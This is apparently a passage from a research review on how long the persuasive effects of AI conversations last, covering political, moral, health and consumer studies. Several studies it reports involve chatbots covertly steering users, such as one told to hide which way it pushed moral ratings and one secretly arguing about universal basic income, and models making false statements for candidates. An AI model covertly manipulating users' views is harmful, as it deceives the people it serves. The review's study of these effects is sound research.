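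| 5–10 months | Talked with an AI about one of ten policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 5–10 months | Talked with a human about one of ten policies (same study) | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

In the one-month study, the two conversations retained an average of 39% of their effect on policy attitudes. If the effect kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, 15% (39% of 39%) would remain after two months and less than 0.01% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would then be about a thousandth of a point, too small for any survey to detect.

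Measured retention after five to ten months was 14%. Differences in how long people waited to answer can't explain the gap between this figure and the one predicted by the constant rate of decay. Even if everyone had answered after only five months, that rate would predict 0.9%, which is below the confidence interval's lower bound of about 3%.

If the persuasive effect faded at a constant rate, about 82% of it would have to survive each month for 14% to remain after ten months. The one-month study found that 39% remained, so the two results are consistent only if the loss slows down. Going from 39% after one month to 14% after ten means keeping about 89% each month over the remaining nine. Because the later estimate is uncertain, the true monthly figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

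This would happen if part of the effect faded and part of it lasted. Suppose a conversation moves attitudes by 12 points, of which 10 shrink by three-quarters every month and 2 stay for good. After one month, 4.5 points remain, or 38% of the original effect. After ten months, the temporary part has effectively gone, leaving 17%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to both results. The curve would look similar if the effect faded at different speeds for different people or issues, because the effects that fade fastest would drop out of the average first.

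The slowdown is inferred from two separate studies, and differences between them could matter. The one-month figures come from conversations with GPT-4o, which used one of eight strategies chosen at random. The later figures come from six models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all told to use information. Their conversations were longer and had a larger immediate effect. Perhaps 80% of that effect would have remained after a month, in which case a constant rate of fading would fit the later figures too. The ten-month estimate of 1.9 points could also be off by more than a point in either direction.

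Surveying the same people after a week, a month and ten months would directly show how the effect changes over time. The only study in the table with two follow-ups is the one on conspiracy beliefs, and it found no decline.

The first month of the curve is the most informative for judging how much these conversations matter politically. A conversation the day before an election could influence a vote with almost its full effect, while one from the previous winter would have lost most of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that real-world impact may therefore depend on how often people talk with an AI.

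### Why conspiracy beliefs may hold better

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs had barely faded after two months, while the effect on policy attitudes had shrunk by around 60% after one month. No study in the table tested both in the same people, so the explanations for this difference are still guesses, some better supported than others.

People may have less reason to go back to an earlier factual belief than to an earlier attitude. Someone who learns that the key photograph in a supposed government cover-up has an ordinary explanation still knows this two months later. Support for a policy depends on people's values and what they are willing to give up, as well as on facts, so an argument that seemed decisive during the conversation may count for less once they remember other considerations.

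But facts also seem to drive persuasion on policy. In the 2025 experiments, providing information was the most effective of the eight strategies, and conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. If facts alone made a change in someone's view last, these effects should have lasted too.

A second possibility is that people keep hearing arguments about immigration and taxes from newspapers, relatives and politicians after the conversation. Someone whom an AI persuaded to support a tax rise will soon come across the case against it, and people in the control group will come across the case for it. Both would narrow the gap between the two groups. But few people hear a new argument each week for a particular conspiracy theory, unless they belong to a community that discusses it.

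Some evidence fits this explanation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and it could substantially move average belief in either direction. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so the people in the 2024 study may have kept their new views partly because nobody argued against them afterwards.

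Tailoring is another possible explanation. In 2024 the AI responded to the specific evidence each person had given, which might have left them with fewer objections to fall back on later. The 2025 experiments tested something similar by giving the AI some participants' initial ratings and their explanations for them. On average, the types of personalisation the researchers tried added less than half a point to the immediate effect. This suggests that tailoring isn't a major source of persuasion on policy, but the researchers didn't report whether it made the effect last longer.

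Finally, the two kinds of study selected people differently. The conspiracy study kept only people whose belief started above the midpoint, and had them discuss a theory they chose. The policy studies assigned people an issue, which many may not have thought about for long. Ratings of an unfamiliar policy could be easier to change and could drift sooner. This can't fully explain the different results either, because the AI had a smaller effect on people who called the conspiracy theory important to their worldview, with an average drop of 5.8 points at the highest level of importance. The published analysis doesn't break down the later surveys by importance.

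### Canvassers and campaign advertising

According to Sevi and Mekik, decades of research on political persuasion by people and campaigns have usually found modest, short-lived effects. By that standard, retaining 36% to 42% of the effect after a month is respectable, and losing most of it within ten months is unsurprising.

Canvassing is the best-known exception. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), a field experiment in Florida, found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to transgender people's experiences.

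This doesn't contradict the 2026 follow-up, in which the human persuaders' effect disappeared. Those persuaders typed messages to strangers about policies such as taxes or transport. In the 2025 study, AI models told to imitate this style of canvassing were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The follow-up figures don't separate the strategies, so we can't tell from them whether the effect of an AI's version would last longer.

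The effects of advertising seem to fade faster. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, a candidate for governor of Texas let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomise when and where about $2 million of advertising ran. Daily polls showed that the adverts had strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences.

AI conversations may have a larger initial effect than adverts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Models arguing for right-wing candidates also made more false statements, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Rival campaigns have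 a strong incentive to expose such claims before polling day. But an advert can reach millions of people who would never spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, and a campaign can run it again the following week.

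## Do changes in moral judgement, choices and behaviour last as long?

The follow-ups described so far mostly measured agreement with political statements or conspiracy theories. A few other experiments followed moral judgements, habits of thought, shopping choices and medical care. Changes in moral judgement were still present after two weeks, but none of these studies checked later. Effects on what people do have mostly been undetectable at follow-up or too uncertain to rely on.

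### Moral ratings after two weeks

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults, mostly through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), then spent five minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating for four scenarios, and chatted about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, for the other four. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

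The chatbot usually argued towards the middle of the scale. If someone's rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it brought up the harm that might follow. If the rating was 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing, so the persuasion was covert.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 of the returning participants had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

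Teng and colleagues found no significant difference when they directly compared the immediate ratings with those from two weeks later. In the abstract, they say that the effect grew stronger over that time, but they based their claim on larger standardised effect sizes at follow-up.

It isn't even clear that the whole effect lasted. People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one on another day, without any persuasion (regression to the mean). The chatbot argued towards the middle whenever a rating was above or below 5, so this drift would look like successful persuasion.

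To check for this, the researchers looked at control scenarios that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings didn't change significantly during the session but had fallen by the follow-up, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. It also suggests that the effect shrank, because the control ratings had moved towards the persuaded ones by a statistically significant amount. The researchers don't say how far the control ratings fell, so we can't calculate retention, but the evidence suggests it was below 100% for leniency.

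The overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. In the moral conversations, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as a success, and that direction is usually towards the middle. In the control conversations, it adds rises and falls together, so they largely cancel out. The index for the moral conversations rose from 0.087 to 0.158 over the two weeks, but drift could account for some or all of that increase.

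Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on these ratings at first, but the effect was no longer detectable two weeks later. The study had so few participants that a small remaining effect could easily have gone undetected.

The claim that participants were unaware of the persuasion rests on indirect evidence. After each conversation, they rated how likeable and convincing the chatbot was, and the persuasive and neutral chatbots scored about the same. Teng and colleagues inferred from this that people hadn't noticed the influence. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is designed to change their minds. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

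### Following rules or weighing outcomes

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which researchers tried to change the principles behind people's judgements, using two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person. The other reasoned from outcomes and favoured whatever did the most good overall.

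The 124 people in the final sample judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without any AI.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better result overall, while in the other half a similar act would achieve much less. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves is relying on rules, and someone who rejects it only when the benefits are small is relying on outcomes. Comparing the two halves gives each person separate scores for reliance on rules and on outcomes, on scales with a standard deviation of about 1.

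People leaned more towards the approach of the chatbot they talked with. In the rule-based chatbot's group, the average rule-based score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 after two weeks. In the outcome-based chatbot's group, the average outcome-based score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44 after two weeks.

Comparing the two groups, adjusted for their starting points, shows how much of each effect lasted. The effect on rule-based leaning fell from 0.88 to 0.50, so 57% remained. The effect on outcome-based leaning fell from 1.00 to 0.83, so 83% remained. The abstract describes the decay as slight, which fits the outcome-based result better than the rule-based one.

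These percentages are rough because the comparison group had also talked with a persuasive chatbot. In a second experiment, which included people who judged the dilemmas without AI, the rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-based leaning and weakened outcome-based leaning. Part of the 1.00-point effect may therefore have come from the rule-based chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that how long the influence lasts depends on the kind of moral leaning. Their evidence is that the fall in rule-based leaning (0.23 points) was statistically significant and the fall in outcome-based leaning (0.16 points) was not. But the two falls are similar in size, and the researchers didn't test whether they differed. With about 60 people in each group, chance could easily make one fall significant and the other not.

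Both moral studies also reused their scenarios at follow-up. People who had discussed the scenario about the teacher with the ruler judged it again two weeks later, so they may have remembered their last answer or the argument for it, and might not judge a new case any differently. A follow-up with unfamiliar scenarios would show whether the principle behind their answers had also changed.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, offers some evidence that the influence reaches beyond the dilemmas. Participants considered 11 policies, such as compulsory organ donation, that the chatbots had not discussed. A statistical model linked the rise in rule-based leaning to a lower willingness to vote for all 11. The researchers measured this straight after the conversations and didn't measure it again.

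### Reflection without a side to argue

The most precise two-week result comes from a study in which the AI took no side on any issue. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 Americans to talk with GPT-4.1 either about intellectual humility (accepting that one's beliefs may be wrong) or about an unrelated topic such as firefighters.

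The main conversation lasted 12 minutes. Participants spent the first four explaining intellectual humility in their own words. They then applied it to some situations, and finally came up with examples where humility helps or its absence causes trouble. The AI kept its replies to 20–40 words and ended each with an open question about what the person had just said.

Participants rated six statements about themselves, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", before the conversation, after it and two weeks later. The conversation raised their scores by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared with the control group. The estimate was the same two weeks later, when 346 people had complete data.

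The researchers directly tested whether the effect had shrunk and found no sign that it had. The best estimate is that it lasted in full, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.09 points, about half of the original effect.

A minority of participants also accounted for most of the average improvement. About 14.5% of the treated group improved by more than measurement error could plausibly explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

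This differs from being argued into a position because participants supplied most of the examples and reasons themselves and knew which quality the conversation was about. Teng's chatbot was also instructed to work through questions and comparisons, but its questions were meant to push people in a direction that they weren't told about.

The humility conversation still pushed people in one direction, because it taught them that humility is good. They were then asked how humble they were, using statements close to what they had just been taught. Some may have learned which answers sound better and remembered them for two weeks. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they measured no behaviour, such as whether people looked up evidence against their own views. Nobody in the study was argued into a position, so it can't show that the effects of reflection last longer than those of persuasion.

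### Vaccination and personal advice

A person can keep a new intention without ever acting on it, or act on it once and forget why. Studies that ask people what they did come closer to measuring the effects that matter, but so far they have found little.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or who weren't sure whether they had. Some parents talked with GPT-4o and others read government leaflets, both for at least three minutes, while a control group did neither. The researchers had given GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and told it to encourage vaccination.

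Immediately afterwards, the leaflets raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 SD. A chatbot writing in its usual style raised it by 0.48 SD, and one limited to short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33 SD. After 45 days, the leaflets still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. Similarly, in the one-month political study, a written message lost less of its effect than a conversation did. However, the leaflets carried the authority of a public health agency, so the written format may not be why their effect lasted longer.

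No group reported vaccinating more children than the control group at either 15 or 45 days. Arranging a vaccination can take longer than 45 days, so a later effect is possible, but there's little reason to expect one because the chatbots' effect on intentions was no longer detectable. About 900 parents answered the last survey, making this one of the larger follow-ups outside politics. Parents in the chatbot groups were more likely to drop out during the first session, mostly because they didn't finish the conversation. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

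People seem readier to act on advice they asked for. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and that the figure was still about 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

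These figures don't measure how long the AI's influence lasts. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may already be planning to, and would count as having followed the advice if the AI agreed. People also reported their own behaviour, and "followed" can cover anything from resigning to updating a CV. People don't adopt everything an AI suggests, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom took moral advice that came with poor reasons.

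### Sustainable products after two months

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tracked product choices for longer. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups each spoke aloud with a different animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The AI talked about packaging and its effects on the environment for at least five minutes.

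Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products of the same price, one with less packaging, in four categories such as shampoo and snacks. Straight after it, people who had spoken with any of the four characters picked on average between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products than the control group. The text chatbot had no measurable effect.

Two months later, 287 people came back. Only the beluga group still clearly differed from the control group, by 0.66 products out of four (confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The other three characters also had positive estimates, and the beluga's lead over their average was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that a talking whale's influence lasts longer than a talking human's.

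It also doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. In between, the researchers invited participants to a second session with the same character. A technical fault left usable records for only 142 people, so the researchers dropped that session from their main analysis, but it could still have influenced the people who took part. The later difference is therefore the effect of being assigned to the whole programme. Among those who returned, the beluga group's unadjusted gain over the control group rose from 0.26 products after the first conversation to 0.49 two months later. A second conversation could explain that rise, but so could chance, because the beluga group had only 50 people. Randomly choosing who gets the second session would test whether it caused the rise.

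The control group, which had no conversation, also improved, from 1.98 low-packaging choices at the start to 2.71 two months later. Answering the same kind of question repeatedly probably taught people what the researchers were interested in. Nobody paid for or received the products, so the task measured what people clicked on, and their real shopping may not have changed.

Experiments with real stakes have not yet given clearer evidence of how long effects last. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let people keep a book they had picked with a chatbot's help or take $1 instead, then let them reconsider after learning which books the chatbot was promoting. This tested whether people changed their choice after disclosure, but not whether the choice lasted for weeks. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on giving was undetectable four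 and a half months later.

### Medical tests after three to six months

The longest follow-up of behaviour uses hospital records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on who answers a survey. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, a medical chatbot to use before their appointment. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits, and patients had access to the chatbot for about half of them.

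When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88% of the time, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to developers' wish to avoid legal liability. Nobody had set the chatbot up to persuade patients, who had come to it for help.

When patients had access to the chatbot, their visits were 4.6 percentage points less likely to end in a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to include a test, from a base of 23%. These averages include everyone offered the chatbot, but patients used it before only 17% of visits. If the offer had no effect on the other visits, using the chatbot raised the chance of a test by about 16 points.

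The researchers then looked at the same patients' visits from October to December, three to six months after the experiment. The effect on prescriptions had faded. Visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, which is about 60% of the original effect. Chen and colleagues call this result marginally significant and treat it as suggestive.

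Their caution is justified. The later figures cover only patients who returned to the hospital, perhaps often for a different complaint, though similar shares of both groups returned. The chatbot's link had expired by then, but patients may have used other AI tools. If so, the experiment changed where they went for advice, and the later tests could reflect new conversations with those tools. Doctors also have to order the tests, but those who had seen patients with chatbot access didn't practise differently once the experiment ended, which suggests that any lasting change came from the patients.

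### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

| Outcome | Delay | Sample | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings (Teng and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 47 people | Still present, but probably smaller for leniency |
| Moral leanings (Lyu and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 124 people | Roughly 57% and 83% retained |
| Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | 2 weeks | 346 people | No detectable decay |
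| Intention to vaccinate (Sehgal and colleagues) | 45 days | About 900 parents | None detectable from the chatbots |
| Low-packaging choices (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | 2 months | 287 people, 50 of them in the beluga group | Clear only for the beluga, after a possible second conversation |
| Medical tests (Chen and colleagues) | 3–6 months | Returning patients from an experiment with 11,666 visits | About 60% retained, but uncertain |

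The best evidence on duration concerns what people say about moral questions and their own thinking, but it covers only two weeks and a few hundred people in total. That is too little to show that these changes last longer than political ones. Effects on policy attitudes had shrunk to about 39% of their original size after a month. If they faded by the same proportion each day, about 62% would have remained after two weeks, which is between the two figures for moral leanings. The moral studies may have ended before most of the fading took place.

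Only the hospital experiment suggests an effect on behaviour that lasted beyond a single offer of access to an AI, and its patients could have kept asking other chatbots for advice.

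## Does influence build up in everyday use?

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to have one conversation with an AI about a chosen topic. In everyday use, people return to the same chatbot day after day, so small influences could add up. But they mostly ask it about things other than politics, so a chatbot with a political aim may seldom have a chance to influence their political views.

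Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further, saying there was no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. A lack of known cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because outsiders would struggle to spot successful covert persuasion. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported a field experiment that directly measured the effect of covert AI persuasion.

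### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot service with web search and voice, like commercial chatbots. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used an ordinary version for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would be familiar with it before any persuasion about the main topic began. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

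A computer then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The covert group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The overt group (632 people) kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on UBI. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

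Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income as a topic on which covert persuasion would have a good chance of working. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many people's views on it are probably unsettled. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which people discuss with chatbots more often than abortion or immigration. And AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

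The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on something like taxes or poverty, then explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if nothing led to it naturally.

After eight weeks, the covert group's attitudes had moved 0.034 SD (0.05 points on a five-point scale) towards the side the chatbot argued, compared with everyone who had used the ordinary chatbot. The result is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

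The researchers also treated one survey question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. The covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The comparison somewhat favours the overt conversation, because participants in that group answered within minutes of it, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so the study can't show how long either effect on UBI attitudes lasted.

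### Why rarity isn't the whole explanation

The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had not encountered it. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and a list of suggested economic topics. This nearly doubled the share who had encountered UBI, but 40% of the covert group never did.

The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to influence people's views on other issues. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. Similarly, an opinionated writing assistant can slant an essay about an issue only if the user decides to write about it.

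If the average effect was small only because few people received the chatbot's arguments, those who did should have moved about as much as people who had the overt conversation. To check this, the researchers estimated the effect on people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives roughly the researchers' estimate of 0.068 SD, which has an interval from zero to 0.136. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else, including people who read only a hedged mention of UBI.

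Even this is only about a fifth of the overt effect. One likely reason is that a brief aside is less persuasive than a whole conversation. The chatbot's sentences naming UBI totalled a median of 54 words in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and people in the covert conversations were busy with another question. The two models used on the platform were able to change people's views, as they moved attitudes to UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a separate test where they openly argued about it.

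Fading could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all. If the overt effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for political conversations, it would still be about 0.14 SD after a month, roughly twice the estimate for people who received the covert arguments.

### A weak test of accumulation

Participants answered one question about UBI in each of seven weekly surveys. The estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, was never statistically significant and did not clearly grow.

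Influence also had little chance to accumulate in the experiment. By the end, participants had averaged only 3.0 conversations mentioning UBI if the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against it, and many of these came in the last three weeks. The surveys therefore show that this amount of covert persuasion, spread over eight weeks, has little cumulative effect, but not what 50 mentions would do.

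The researchers also compared people likely to receive more arguments with people likely to receive fewer. They fed conversations from the first four weeks back to the covert chatbot and counted how often it would have brought up UBI. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes didn't move measurably more. However, the average effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between these groups.

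### A hint that the effect fades quickly

After seeing the data, the researchers looked at people who, shortly before the final survey, had written something that gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI. They could identify these openings in all three groups, whether or not the chatbot used them.

| Most recent opening | People | Covert effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day as the survey | 289 | 0.122 |
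| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 |
| Everyone | 2,566 | 0.034 |

Each row includes the people in the rows above it, so the decline is steeper than it looks. Simple averaging suggests an effect of about 0.04 SD for people whose latest opening was between one and seven days before the survey, and no effect for people with no opening that week.

This is what we'd expect if each mention shifted attitudes for a day or two and then wore off. It would also explain why the weekly surveys showed no growth. But the study didn't randomise when the openings occurred, and people who had discussed money or work the day before the survey may be easier to persuade on UBI than people who hadn't. People who had more openings during the eight weeks didn't show a larger effect, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for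 the 24-hour group, about 0.03 to 0.17 SD, includes the average effect for everyone. A better test would randomise how long before the survey the chatbot last raised UBI.

### Covert persuasion when people do discuss the topic

In an earlier test on the same platform, participants reliably raised the subject because Velez and colleagues paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. The test took place in July 2026, during the weeks of ordinary use. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue to a random half of participants that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account.

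The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, or 60% of the original, though the estimate is uncertain enough that anything from about an eighth of the effect to all of it could have remained. Between five and eight weeks after the first measurement, the effect was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, about 16% of the original, and no longer detectable.

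These retention figures are rough. The researchers took the first measurement while the instruction was still active, the group of people who responded changed somewhat between surveys, and the researchers did not register the test in advance. Still, the pattern resembles the one for overt political conversations, where a large part of the effect fades early and the rest fades more slowly.

Most of the effect came from two questions about harm. The slanted chatbot reduced people's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD at first and by about 0.10 SD eight weeks later. Their overall judgement of whether social media does more good than harm changed less, and that change was not detectable in any later survey.

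The immediate effect was about five times as large as the covert effect on UBI, even though the chatbot hid its aim in both cases. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to explain the small UBI effect. A bigger difference is that people in the July test had set out to discuss the topic, although it may also be easier to change minds about social media.

### What the users noticed

At the end of the eight weeks, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the platform felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. The covert group's ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.12 SD for bias and 0.13 SD for persuasion, a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The average persuasion rating would have risen by the same amount if one person in fifteen had rated it two points higher and nobody else had noticed anything.

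The difference between the groups shows that the hidden instruction made some people more suspicious. It doesn't show whether they connected their suspicion with UBI or thought their own views had changed.

The overt conversation was much easier to recognise, but it also changed attitudes far more. Compared with the chat about autumn, it raised ratings of persuasive intent by 1.55 SD and ratings of bias by 1.28 SD. For both the overt and covert conversations, the increase in perceived persuasion, in SDs, was roughly four times the change in attitudes. The covert effect is too imprecise to take that ratio literally, but there is no sign that the covert chatbot changed attitudes more relative to the suspicion it raised.

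People in the covert group were also less willing to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD in each case. But they trusted it about as much as the other groups did and sent a similar number of messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to persuade its users covertly could lose some of them. The study found only weaker intentions to stay, and the researchers were paying participants to use the platform, so the commercial cost is uncertain.

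### How far the result carries over

The experiment's design probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. UBI was a favourable topic, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the added news stories and suggested topics steered them towards the economy. The effect could be even smaller without payment or on an issue where people have firm views.

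Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many issues, choose which sources the chatbot cites, or continue for years. Participants had used the platform for only about four weeks before the covert persuasion on UBI began. They also knew they were in a study and had consented to possibly seeing persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

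Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters who received an invitation enrolled, and participants were somewhat more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

### Biased answers on every trial

Frequency matters because fading limits how far influence can build up. Suppose each exposure shifts someone by 1 unit and a share *r* of any shift remains at the next exposure. The total then levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). If 39% remains after a month, as in the one-month study of political conversations, monthly exposure levels off at about 1.6 units. At the same rate of fading, about 97% remains after a day, so daily exposure levels off at about 32 units. This calculation overstates the effect of repetition if an argument moves people less after they have heard it many times, but it shows why a few mentions in eight weeks and constant exposure could have very different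 results.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied something much closer to constant exposure. They showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" half of the time, but an initial group of 50 people chose it 53% of the time. When the researchers trained an AI on these slightly biased answers, it classified the faces as "more sad" 65% of the time.

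A new group then did the task with this AI for 300 trials. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers became steadily more biased, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't have been copying its answer to that set of faces. The bias did not grow among people who did the task with another person's answers.

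The difference came partly from the AI's stronger bias and partly from what people believed about it. When the researchers described the same AI as a person, the share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55%.

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that guessed too high, and one that made random errors. People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

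These experiments show that influence from an AI can build up, and that people can underestimate it. But participants saw the AI's answer on every trial, always slanted the same way, and had no settled opinion about the faces or dots to return to. The influence also grew over a few hundred quick judgements, so the experiments don't show how much of it would remain weeks later.

### Repeated conversations and growing trust

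Repeated use could also matter indirectly, by making people more willing to accept what a chatbot tells them. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the AI remembered earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile of each person based on a long questionnaire, and for a third, it had no personal information.

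People in all three groups felt closer to the AI as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had little effect on these changes. Closeness rose at about the same rate in every group, and people with a personalised AI were initially less willing to take its advice than people without one.

Everyone in the study had daily conversations, so there was no control group to show how much the ratings would have risen without them. The researchers also did not test whether the closer relationship made the AI more persuasive on a particular issue. In the UBI experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

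In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data that could help fill this gap. Once a week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults each talked with the same AI model about the same topic. The topic was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, people rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

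The paper describes the dataset but doesn't test whether influence accumulated. The data could only partly answer that question, because there was no control group and people estimated how much they had changed instead of rating their position before and after. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, and those who returned every week may have been the ones who enjoyed the conversations.

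### Switching a social media algorithm on and off

The best field evidence that repeated exposure can shift political views comes from a social media feed, not a chatbot. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed selects and ranks posts, while the chronological feed shows the newest posts from accounts the person follows.

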